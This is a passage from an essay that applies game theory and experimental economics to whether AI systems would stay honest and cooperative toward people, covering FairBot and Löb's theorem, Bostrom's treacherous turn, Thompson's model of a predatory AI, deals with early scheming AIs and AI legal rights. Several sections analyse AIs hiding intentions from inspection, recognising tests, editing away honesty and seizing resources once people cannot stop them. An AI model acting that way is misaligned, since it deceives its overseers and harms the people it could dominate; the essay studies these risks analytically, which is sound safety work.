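Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects that it would be better still to appear trustworthy while remaining self-interested. Gauthier's answer was that people are too translucent to manage this. Parfit replies that Gauthier shows at most that trustworthiness is useful while people are negotiating. Suppose the profit-seeking bicycle seller wins a contract on Monday because the buyer can see that it is disposed to deliver. By Friday the buyer has paid, and the seller would gain by losing that disposition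 just long enough to break its promise. Trustworthiness may still be useful when people have to keep their promises, if they are negotiating something else by then, but some promises can be broken secretly and quickly. People find it hard to drop a disposition for an afternoon, but this might not be hard for software that can edit itself.

Another of Parfit's examples shows that when people can read each other's dispositions well, credible threats can be rewarded as well as credible honesty. Two people on a desert island can read each other perfectly. One becomes disposed to carry out threats and regularly threatens to set off a bomb that would kill them both, hoping to make the other a slave. The other's only defence is to become disposed to ignore threats. Each gains something from having a disposition the other can see, but if the first ever makes a threat in a careless moment, the other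 will ignore it and both will die.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation. He argues that the model still applies only to a single actor entering a population of people who follow simple rules and are not themselves rational actors. The formula treats r as fixed, but if everybody is choosing a disposition at once, r depends on the choices the formula is supposed to guide.

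### Emotions that are hard to fake

Gauthier's argument requires people to be translucent, and the economist Robert Frank offered a reason they might be. In *Passions within Reason* (1988) he argued that emotions such as guilt, anger and love act as commitments. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a friend has a reason not to do it even when nobody would find out. Others will value that person as a partner, but only if they can detect the feeling. Frank pointed to signs that people can't easily produce or suppress at will, such as blushing, tone of voice and some facial expressions. If guilt is hard to fake, the easiest way to look like someone who would feel it may be to feel it.

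Of the mechanisms considered so far, this one would do most to reward the honest bicycle seller over the profit seeker, but it doesn't get rid of cheats, because checking people takes effort. Suppose a cooperator can give up 0.6 of the 3 points from mutual cooperation to be sure of finding another cooperator, which leaves 2.4. A cooperator who doesn't check earns 3 points times the share of cooperators in the population, so checking is worthwhile only when that share is below 80%. When cooperators check, cheats have to deal with one another for 1 point each. Once the share rises above 80%, cooperators stop checking and cheats thrive. The population therefore settles near four cooperators to one cheat, which fits the earlier observation that sociopathy has neither taken over nor died out.

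Even when people can't fully hide a plan to cheat, the reward for cooperating need not depend on having a conscience. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) considers players who believe that others may notice when they switch to cheating, for instance by sensing their guilt. This assumption reproduces many of the regularities in how people play the prisoner's dilemma and several similar games. Suppose two players both intend to cooperate, and if one switches to cheating, the other notices with probability a and cheats too. Switching earns 5 − 4a points on average, compared with 3 for cooperating, so it gives no advantage once a reaches one half. A completely selfish player who was bad at hiding plans would make the same calculation. Frank's argument therefore also requires that the visible sign be tied to caring about others, not merely to what someone is about to do.

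Frank's argument is hard to apply to AI systems because training directly shapes their tone and wording. A warm or guilty manner therefore isn't good evidence of the disposition behind it. To learn about that disposition, a partner would have to examine how the system works inside.

### Programs that read each other's code

Researchers have studied an idealised version of this in open-source games, where each player submits a program that receives the other program's code before choosing a move. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a *program equilibrium* for such games in 2004. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines this as a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one after seeing the other's.

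A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and no opponent can exploit them. But CliqueBot would defect against a program that behaved identically but whose code differed by one space. FairBot avoids this by searching for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise.

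It looks as if two FairBots would get stuck, each waiting for the other to commit first. The argument that they cooperate goes like this:

1. By its design, FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.
2. When the opponent is also FairBot, this becomes: "If there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates with FairBot." Anyone can prove this sentence by inspecting the code.
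3. A result in logic called Löb's theorem says that if a suitable formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.
4. There is therefore a proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Both programs find it and cooperate.

FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of work at MIRI, developed this approach. Two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages.

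The original FairBot can search for ever, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that, if the limit is large enough, versions with a limited search still cooperate with each other instead of running out of time and cheating, as one might have expected. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

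These programs reward more than a good record, since FairBot responds to what its opponent is going to do. But they don't reward kindness, because a programmer who cares only about profit can submit FairBot and get the full benefit. Another program, PrudentBot, also checks how its opponent would treat DefectBot, which always cheats. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but cheats CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. So even when players can see each other's dispositions completely, a program may exploit those that cooperate unconditionally while rewarding conditional cooperation.

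Reading code is also difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* recounts that in a 2013 tournament, analysing programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a follow-up tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents. Language models may make this analysis easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, models wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it.

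### When only one side can read the other

Suppose a person plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with an AI system and can't tell how it will choose. The AI earns more by cheating, as in any one-shot game of this kind. FairBot changes this because its choice depends on what its opponent will actually do. The person can't make their choice depend on the AI's in that way, however well the AI can predict theirs.

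The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares making an agreement with a superintelligence to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so the buyer should pay only if the chance that the car works is at least 80%. Some dealers can tell who knows about cars, and they sell working ones to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. Their honesty towards mechanics is perfectly reliable but doesn't help other buyers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to behave similarly, keeping agreements with other superintelligences that can examine its reasoning but not with people.

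Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which people consider letting a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the future. Even a sincere promise from the young AI might not help, because people would have to know how the resulting superintelligence will make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare this to the way most adults don't feel bound by promises they made when they were four. They also doubt that people could rely on lie-detection tools or safeguards that the AI supplied, since a capable enough AI could design them to fail.

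Cooperation doesn't strictly require proof, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe proof as a stand-in for more general reasoning. Gauthier's condition requires only that cooperators recognize each other often enough relative to how often they are exploited. Imperfect methods of inspecting AI systems might meet this condition if the systems can't anticipate or evade the inspection. The condition becomes much harder to meet if a system's ability to hide its intentions improves faster than people's ability to detect them.

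### What training among other agents selects for

Even if honesty can benefit an agent, training has to produce it. Richard Ngo's essay *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* discusses both the hopes and the dangers of training AI systems together. Competition between people may have driven the growth of human intelligence, and cooperation led to language and shared knowledge. But competition may also have produced deception, manipulation and a desire for power. Ngo adds that it isn't clear what good behaviour would look like in a training environment that lacks the real-world tasks people want done. On the other hand, training many agents together might let developers teach them group norms.

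In the discussion below the essay, one reader notes that honesty evolved among many agents too, and leans towards optimism. Another replies that honesty evolved because groups benefited from ways to make sincere commitments or put liars at a disadvantage. This second reader expects deception to do better when a single AI learns among people who don't adapt to it, because that pressure is missing. The first reader suggests that groups of AIs might face the right pressure, but the second doubts that this would happen by default.

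The biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of dying. If the child is the carrier's own child or sibling, there is an even chance that the child has the gene too, so the gene saves five copies of itself for each one it loses. For a nephew or grandchild the ratio is 2.5 to 1, and for a first cousin it is 1.25 to 1. By the same arithmetic, the ratio is 10 to 1 for an AI system saving an identical copy of itself, while saving an unrelated human gives no benefit.

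Developers choose what to score when they train AI, so training doesn't have to favor the same behavior as natural selection. If they score each agent separately on its profits, an undetected lie raises the liar's score. If they score teams on what they produce together, lies between teammates lower the score, but lies to rival teams may still raise it. Ngo expects companies to deploy advanced AI as large groups of copies working together, which would make honesty within the group especially useful. This arrangement wouldn't give the copies a reason to be honest with customers or human overseers. One reader asks whether AIs that evolved to be honest would be honest only with other AIs, and the discussion leaves this open.

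### Soares's objections to learned kindness

Even if an AI faces the right pressure and that pressure includes people, it may not come to care about them. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares gives four reasons to doubt that it would. One is that other traits can provide the benefits that kindness gave our ancestors. If kindness helped people form alliances, an AI might get the same benefit from a history of honest dealing, from a mind that others can easily inspect, or from merging completely with its allies.

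The usual reply is that a learner tends to keep whatever worked early on, rather than picking the best method from a complete list. Useful habits may come to be valued for their own sake, as both sides accept happened in humans. Giving a regular partner's wishes some weight may also take less computation than working out each time what satisfying them will bring in return. This makes such a shift more plausible, but doesn't show that kindness is easier to learn than a rule such as "never lie to anyone who keeps records".

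Soares next objects that many details of human kindness depended on our ancestors' circumstances. A mind that takes on some of its partners' goals still has to settle how much weight to give them, how long to stay patient, and which kinds of cheating to guard against. Power corrupts humans, and a slightly different sort of power might corrupt an AI in a slightly different way that people wouldn't know to watch for. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about honour in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they say an AI's taste for keeping promises might be as far from what people mean by honour as a taste for ice cream is from the goal of having descendants.

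Some readers sympathetic to shard theory agree that kindness won't appear by default, but think a stable region of kind minds does exist. They think a developer doesn't need to repeat human evolution, because the human brain can be studied as a working example of a system that learns to care about others. They also doubt that an AI needs to copy everyday human kindness in detail. They think it matters most that the AI cares about others for their own sake at all, which they agree is hard to achieve. Their reply supports deliberately designing a kind AI better than it supports the original hope that dealing with other agents would be enough to make an AI kind.

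A third objection is that empathy may depend on how a mind represents others. Soares thinks people may model other people's minds with much the same machinery they use for their own. If so, imagining someone else's pain could easily make them feel something like pain. An AI might have no single thing that corresponds to pain, and might represent people in a completely different format from the one it uses for itself. The same social rewards could then teach it to predict people's suffering without making it care about that suffering.

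The same readers reply that if kindness depends on a particular design choice, developers should make that choice. Some also expect AI systems to share machinery between models of themselves and models of others, because machine learning tends to find easy shortcuts like this one. Soares presents the empathy story, which is not settled science, only as an example of how much could depend on such details. His wider point could still hold if the story turned out to be wrong.

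### Whether reflection removes values that began as tools

Soares's remaining objection is that an AI may throw away the kindness it has learned once it examines itself. Suppose it behaves kindly when thinking about particular people but reaches ruthless conclusions when thinking about game theory in the abstract. If it notices the conflict, it might decide that the game theory is right and replace its kindness with other tools that do the same job. Or it might notice that its kindness operates only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could then extend its kindness to people it can't see, or get rid of it. Soares thinks small differences in how a mind settles such questions could have very large effects. He compares this to someone who loves mocking political opponents but has a slight doubt about it, and eventually gives it up even though the desire to mock was stronger than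 the doubt.

The reply is that an agent that already values kindness for its own sake, and approves of valuing it, will try to avoid changes that would remove that value. Imagine two bicycle sellers that learned to disclose cracks in their bicycles after getting bad reviews. One does so only to avoid more bad reviews, while the other has come to want its buyers to know the truth. Both then discover that reviews no longer affect sales. The first has no further reason to disclose cracks, but the second still wants its buyers to know the truth, and learning where its honesty came from doesn't by itself give it a reason to stop. Parents who learn why natural selection favoured love for children go on loving theirs. Yudkowsky's own example of contraception also suggests that desires can survive after people recognise and reject the purpose they evolved to serve.

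But the second seller still wants profit too, and its honesty now costs money and brings nothing in return. If it judges its habits only by how much they earn, it will try to get rid of its honesty. Parfit's argument for dropping a disposition once it no longer benefits the agent assumes that the agent judges by self-interest in this way. If the seller instead judges its habits by everything it currently values, including honesty, it may stay honest. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously make an agent more likely to use one procedure than the other. Soares gives good reasons to think that the result depends on the procedure, but less reason to think that most procedures would discard kindness.

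An agent is probably most likely to drop a value while it has only partly learned it. At least one of the readers who defend the possibility of stable kindness accepts that making a value permanent before the agent endorses it is not trivial. An agent that still treats honesty partly as a tool, and becomes able to rewrite itself just as it stops needing its partners, would have the means and a reason to drop honesty.

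## What theory says when one side is much stronger

Hume's sensible knave lives among people who could punish him if they caught him. In the same book, *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a rational species living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment, whatever we did to it. He thinks humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing that we chose to take. On his account, people respect property because everyone gains when everyone does so, and we would gain nothing by respecting the property of creatures who can't hit back.

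If a superintelligence arrives, people may be the weaker species. An AI that was honest only because honesty was useful would then have no reason to be honest, while an AI that cared about people would still have a reason to be gentle. Hume's own example suggests that gentleness can fail too. He remarked that Europeans' superiority over the "Indians" they colonised tempted them to see these people as a weaker species, and that they abandoned humanity as well as justice in their treatment of them.

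Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how such a change might look from outside. An AI with goals its makers would reject behaves well while it is weak, because they would otherwise switch it off or retrain it. Its behavior improves as it becomes more capable, because it better understands what they want to see. Once they can no longer stop it, it acts on its own goals without warning. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. Sobel's hostile adviser also waits for the right moment, but it loses a client by lying, while the AI no longer needs anyone it has deceived. Before the turn, makers who tracked the AI's conduct would have seen it improve steadily as its abilities grew, and might have concluded that smarter systems are safer.

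### Four ways to restrain a stronger AI

The treacherous turn assumes that a much stronger AI would gain by turning on people. Thompson (2025) questions this in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, using a model based on the economics of predatory government. In the model, an AI that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

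At first, people can still punish theft, for instance by fining the AI or limiting its electricity. The threat works only if people lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. If they lose 5 points by tolerating a theft and 3 by punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose 8 by punishing it, they will let it go, and an AI that foresees this will steal.

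In the next case, the AI is too strong for people to punish, but they can move to neighbouring regions controlled by equally strong AIs. If the local AI takes everything, people leave and never return. It may therefore do better to "skim", taking little enough that they stay.

In the third case, people can't leave because one AI rules everywhere or the AIs collude. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who in 1993 compared a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who rules one territory. The stationary bandit does better by taxing people than by taking everything, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. An AI that rules everyone has a similar stake in what people produce.

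The same condition determines whether the AI restrains itself in the second and third cases. Let S be what it gets in the round in which it takes everything, T the levy it could collect every round, and s what it gets in each later round after taking everything. A permanent levy is worth T/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth S now and s in every later round, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The levy is at least as good when

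T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, and rearranging gives

**δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)**

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the threshold for δ is 4/8 = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the levy is worth 60 points and taking everything is worth 28. This is the same condition as for grim trigger, because the AI again weighs a one-time gain against a loss in every later round. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient enough, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

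Thompson's last case follows Peter Leeson's study of bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. The AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to protect future output. People respond by producing only what they need to live on. That leaves too little zinc to be worth stealing, so the AI has to pay in advance to get more. Suppose the zinc would be worth 8 points to the AI after paying, and ignoring people would bring it 4. The AI then pays if it values a point at delivery at least half as much as a point now.

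### How much protection the model gives

In the rivalry and lone-ruler cases, the AI never trades. Thompson assumes that it gains more from a levy than from buying, so it takes less than it could but always takes something. The levy that brings a lone ruler the most may also be harsh. Suppose people would produce 100 tonnes of zinc if nobody taxed them, and one tonne less for every percentage point of levy. The ruler collects the most at 50%, when people produce 50 tonnes and keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the levy. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery: a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that they increased what it could extract. This is far from intended values, although it would meet Yudkowsky's very low standard, which requires only that someone survives.

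Rivalry between AIs protects people only if a neighbouring AI would treat them better. Thompson assumes that the neighbour would take less from them, perhaps because it is kinder or has less use for zinc.

In the model's payoffs, people in the last case, who are paid in advance, do as well as they would under ordinary trade and better than the subjects of a lone ruler, although Thompson describes people as worse off in each case than in the one before. This is because they can refuse to produce, while the lone ruler's subjects have no choices at all. An AI strong enough to take everything could probably also threaten people until they worked, which would make refusal ineffective.

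Restraint in the second and third cases also requires that the AI suffer a lasting loss if it takes everything, so s must be smaller than T. This is plausible as long as only human miners produce zinc. If the AI can run the mines with robots, s includes whatever the robots produce.

| Yield per round after taking everything (s) | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
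| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.5 | 0.89 |
| 6 or more | No value below 1 is enough |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But once s is as large as T, even a perfectly patient AI takes everything.

Patience may even help to bring this about, because a patient AI is the kind most likely to invest in replacing people. Suppose the AI can spend ten rounds building robots that will yield 7 points a round without people. Until the robots are ready, s is 2, and an AI with δ = 0.9 collects its levy of 6. Once they are ready, taking everything brings 10 points and then 7 in every later round, which beats the levy at any discount factor. An observer would see ten rounds of restraint followed by a treacherous turn.

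Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might pay it to stop, as they might pay a polluting factory. But it is hard to see what they could pay with if the AI has no use for anything they own or make.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

Thompson expects a superintelligence to value human output because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that workers should do the jobs for which they give up the least valuable other work. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing her own return would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. An AI that is better than people at everything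 might likewise hire them to maintain its servers, if the computing power needed to steer robots is worth more to it elsewhere.

Under this principle, both sides can gain from a trade, but the weaker side may still not earn enough to live on. Suppose Betty's food, rent and heating come to $200 for every hour she works. A fee of $300 covers that. If AIs bid up the price of land and electricity until the same upkeep costs $600, Betty can't live on her fee, because Alice will never pay more than $500. Betty would still be better off with the job than without it, but she would have to cover the shortfall from her savings, which would eventually run out.

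Salib and Goldstein accept an extreme version of this problem, in which an AI is limited by energy and people use energy less efficiently than it does. The AI then does best by seizing the power supply and letting people starve. They are more hopeful about an AI limited by computer chips, because people don't need chips to live. They add that a very capable AI might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But chip factories use land, water and electricity, so in the long run an AI that is short of chips may also want many of the things people need to live.

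Comparative advantage also doesn't show that trade is better than seizure. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty. If she could take Betty's house and rent it out for more than that, she would gain more, and only the law or her conscience would stop her. Economists usually apply comparative advantage to parties who can't take each other's property, but a superintelligence might be able to.

### Promises made while the AI is weak

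While people still have bargaining power, they might let a young AI grow in return for a promised share of the future. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting superintelligence to break the promise, since it would have nothing to fear from doing so.

In one test case, both sides badly want a deal. A laboratory and its AI know that a reckless developer is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. People still couldn't tell whether the first AI's commitment would last. Once it had grown more powerful, the AI could reason that people would have released it whether or not it was going to keep its word, so keeping its word gained it nothing. The promise would bind the AI only if people would really have refused to release an AI that was going to break it.

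This argument is strong against deals that a superintelligence has to honour later. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes more modest deals with such weaker AIs, specifically those that secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI could reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. The foundation would probably hold most of it until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

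The early AI has a reason to consider a deal with people because more capable systems will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. Suppose that without a deal the early AI has a 1% chance of controlling the future, a later misaligned AI has a 30% chance and people have a 69% chance. If the early AI helps people and gives up its own 1% chance, the later AI's chance falls to 10% and people's rises to 90%. In return, people promise the early AI 5% of whatever they end up with. It can then expect 4.5% of the future instead of 1%, and people can expect 85.5% instead of 69%. Even if the early AI doubts that people will keep the promise, it expects to gain as long as it thinks there is more than about a 22% chance that they will.

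Redwood Research thinks the main difficulty is making human promises believable. People would pay the AI only after it has helped and newer systems have replaced it, and by then they are the stronger side and have little to fear from cheating. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that developers routinely deceive AIs in tests, control most of what they see, and break no law by defrauding them. Under the draft policy, a company would reserve special tags for statements it guarantees to be true, strip those tags from users' messages, and log each use. The company would also keep the data needed to compensate AIs it had deceived.

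There is little evidence yet on whether offering AIs deals changes what they do. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They let Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted the deal over 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money had no more effect than a chance to take the objection to Fish. The article also raises the possibility that paying for confessions could teach an AI to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

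Such deals would protect people by making a later takeover less likely, and they don't rely on a superintelligence to keep its word. But they protect the early AI only if people honor them.

### Legal rights and dependable trade

Salib and Goldstein would use the law to make trade between people and AIs more dependable. Under present law an AI is its owner's property. It can't keep what it earns or sue a customer who fails to pay, and its owner may delete it. A misaligned AI that could plausibly win a fight therefore has little to lose by starting one, and people who realise this have a reason to attack first. They model this as another prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, while a side that attacks an unprepared opponent gets 5,000 and leaves it with nothing.

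One proposal would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. No court could enforce an agreement not to take over the world, because the winner could abolish the court. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, and many small bargains may be worth more than a war. If each trade brings each side 3 points, 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

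That calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But discounting limits the value of all future trade to 3/(1 − δ) points, which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is lower, no number of trades is enough. With one trade a day, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing next year at about 80% as much as this year, which isn't very demanding, but with one trade a month it means valuing next year at more than 99% as much.

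Peace may fail even when both sides would gain more from trading than from attacking. Suppose permanent trade is worth 6,000 points to each side. Both do best if both trade, but a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so each should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would help with this too, by showing AIs that people intend to trade.

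These rights are meant to protect people from moderately powerful AIs, which could do great harm but would suffer heavy losses in a war. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could overpower humanity at will and had no need of human work. But a moderately powerful AI could use its earnings to become that powerful, keeping every contract until it no longer needed to. They would therefore deny AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, and would penalise them for acquiring weapons or political influence. Such penalties could deter an AI that owns property, because it has something to lose.

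They also argue that, at worst, rights delay a war that would otherwise come at once, though they accept that the later war could be harder to win. This assumes that people and a moderately powerful, misaligned AI will fight if the AI has no rights. If developers could contain such an AI without giving it rights, letting it get rich would create a new danger.

Other writers hope that AIs would accept limits they considered fair. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that a transparent system for responding to dangerous AIs could build trust and reduce conflict if AIs accept less freedom in return for a place in society and people accept the cost of running the system. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that threatening to destroy an AI works only if the AI values its own survival and people keep a permanent advantage over it. Sekatskaya proposes a social contract that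 benefits both sides, but an AI that became much more powerful than people would still need a reason to stay in the contract.

### Many AIs that still need one another

Other AIs might supply that reason. Sekatskaya suggests that AIs would keep to a social contract partly because it protected them from each other. An AI that no longer needs people may still want chips, energy or peace from its equals, in which case the usual benefits of a good reputation apply among AIs. AIs may also be better than people at making binding agreements. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two superintelligences jointly supervising the construction of a third that both trust, and giving it power in small steps until it can carry out their bargain. AIs that can read each other's code could use a more direct method, like that of FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with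 it.

These arrangements protect the AIs that take part. They might also protect people if the AIs compete for what people produce, but that protection ends when the AIs can produce the same things more cheaply themselves.

AIs might also respect human property because each worries about losing its own. If the strong start taking from the weak, an AI of middling strength could reasonably fear that it will be next. But the AIs could agree to take only from humans, a rule that is simple and easy to check. That might reassure most of them, especially if they are about equally strong. Humans would probably be safer if the AIs were very unequal, or if the AIs had come to rely on human courts and property records that would be hard to replace.

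### Judgment by stronger agents met later

An AI with no equals on Earth might still meet something stronger, such as an alien civilisation or a more advanced AI built elsewhere. It might also be living in someone else's simulation. A stronger agent might base its treatment of the AI on how the AI had treated weaker creatures. If so, the AI has a selfish reason to spare even people who, like Hume's imagined species, have nothing to trade and no way to resist.

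An AI might give up very little by sparing people. Suppose people need a millionth of the resources within the AI's reach, and a merciful judge would take everything from an AI that had destroyed its makers. Sparing people is then worthwhile if the AI thinks it has more than a one in a million chance of meeting such a judge. At such low probabilities, however, the AI also has to consider judges with other values. One might hate waste and punish an AI for leaving resources with people. The argument therefore works only if the probability of a merciful judge exceeds that of a merciless one by at least one in a million.

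A judge might care how an AI treated the weak, because a judge that fears meeting something stronger has its own reason to support a rule that protects them. But it could also care only about how the AI treated other powerful agents, or not care about the AI's past at all. The AI could also destroy the evidence, or keep a few people alive to make it look as though it had treated humans well.

The simulation version works only if the AI can't tell whether its situation is real. Sekatskaya describes research in which models internally labelled test scenarios as "fake" and "fictional" before writing anything. An AI that becomes good at recognising people's tests may grow more confident that it isn't being tested, but it might still fail to recognise a test designed by something far more capable than people.

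## Experiments with people

In a laboratory, researchers can change how much people depend on one another while keeping the rest of the situation the same. They can make another meeting more or less likely, announce which round will be the last, take away the other side's power to refuse an offer, or hide who did what. If people behave well only because they need others, their good behaviour should decline with each change that reduces that need.

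### The chance of another round

Nobody can play a game for ever in a laboratory, so experimenters usually let a computer decide at random after each round whether the game continues. A 75% chance of another round stands in for a discount factor of 0.75, and games then last four rounds on average. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. From these data they estimated how many people would cooperate in the first round of a game with the payoffs of a well-known 1978 experiment:

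| Experience | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Newcomers respond only a little to the chance of another round. With experience, they respond strongly, learning by trial and error to cooperate in lasting relationships and to cheat in brief ones.

People also worry about partners who might cheat them. In the earlier game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, permanent cooperation becomes an equilibrium at δ = 0.5. But cooperating with someone who always cheats earns 0 points in the first round, when cheating would have earned 1. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always cheat, playing grim trigger is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.6. At δ = 0.75, it is worthwhile if the chance of a grim-trigger partner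 is at least 20%, and at δ = 0.9 a chance of about 6% is enough.

This stricter condition predicts behaviour better than the basic one. By the seventh game, 56% of people opened by cooperating in settings where cooperation was the better choice against an even mix of the two strategies, compared with 16% in other settings. But some settings that met the condition still had little cooperation. Luck also mattered, as people whose previous partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to do the same with the next one.

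Three strategies account for most of what people did in these games: cheating throughout, grim trigger and Tit for Tat. In nearly every setting, few people cooperated unconditionally.

Strong incentives can also hide differences in character, as they did with the two bicycle sellers. In one experiment, 168 people first decided how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger who had no say, and 70% gave something. They then played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. When the chance of another round was one in eight, the people who had given money cooperated more than those who had kept everything. When it was seven in eight, which made cooperation profitable, the two groups cooperated equally.

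### When people know the last round

People who know when a game will end learn to cheat near the end, but they don't all cheat from the start, though backward induction predicts they would. How far the cheating spreads depends on the payoffs. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one with students at New York University, who played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds.

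In every version, each player earned 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both cheated. In the easy version, someone who cheated a cooperator earned 63 and left the cooperator with 22. In the hard version, the cheater earned 87 and the cooperator 5.

| Version | Cooperation in first round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
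| Hard, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

As people played more of the easy eight-round games, they cooperated more at the start of each game and less at the end. Both changes fit what many of them learned to do: cooperate with a cooperative partner up to a certain round, then cheat from then on. The share of play consistent with such a plan rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. If a partner plans to start cheating in round 7, the best reply is to start in round 6. Among pairs who got past the first round without cheating, the most common round for the first cheat came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

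Embrey and colleagues tested whether longer games encourage cooperation simply because people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. They chose payoffs that made cooperation equally attractive, given its risks, in the hard eight-round game and the easy four-round game. People opened by cooperating at similar rates in both, which suggests that they responded more to the value of continued cooperation than to the number of rounds they had to reason through.

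The researchers also fitted a learning model to each participant and used the models to simulate much longer experiments. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation in the early rounds lasted through 1,000 simulated games, although it was still slowly declining. When the same simulated people faced the hard payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. The same people could therefore look like dependable partners or habitual cheats, depending on how much they gained by cheating.

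Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked participants what they expected their partners to do and found their answers generally accurate. Participants also expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a known end than in games without one. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games of fixed length.

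### The people who keep cooperating

A single laboratory session is too short to show whether cooperation would eventually disappear. One group of researchers therefore had the same people play online for 20 weekdays in August 2015. Each day they played 20 games of ten rounds with anonymous partners chosen at random. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, and they played about 375 games each.

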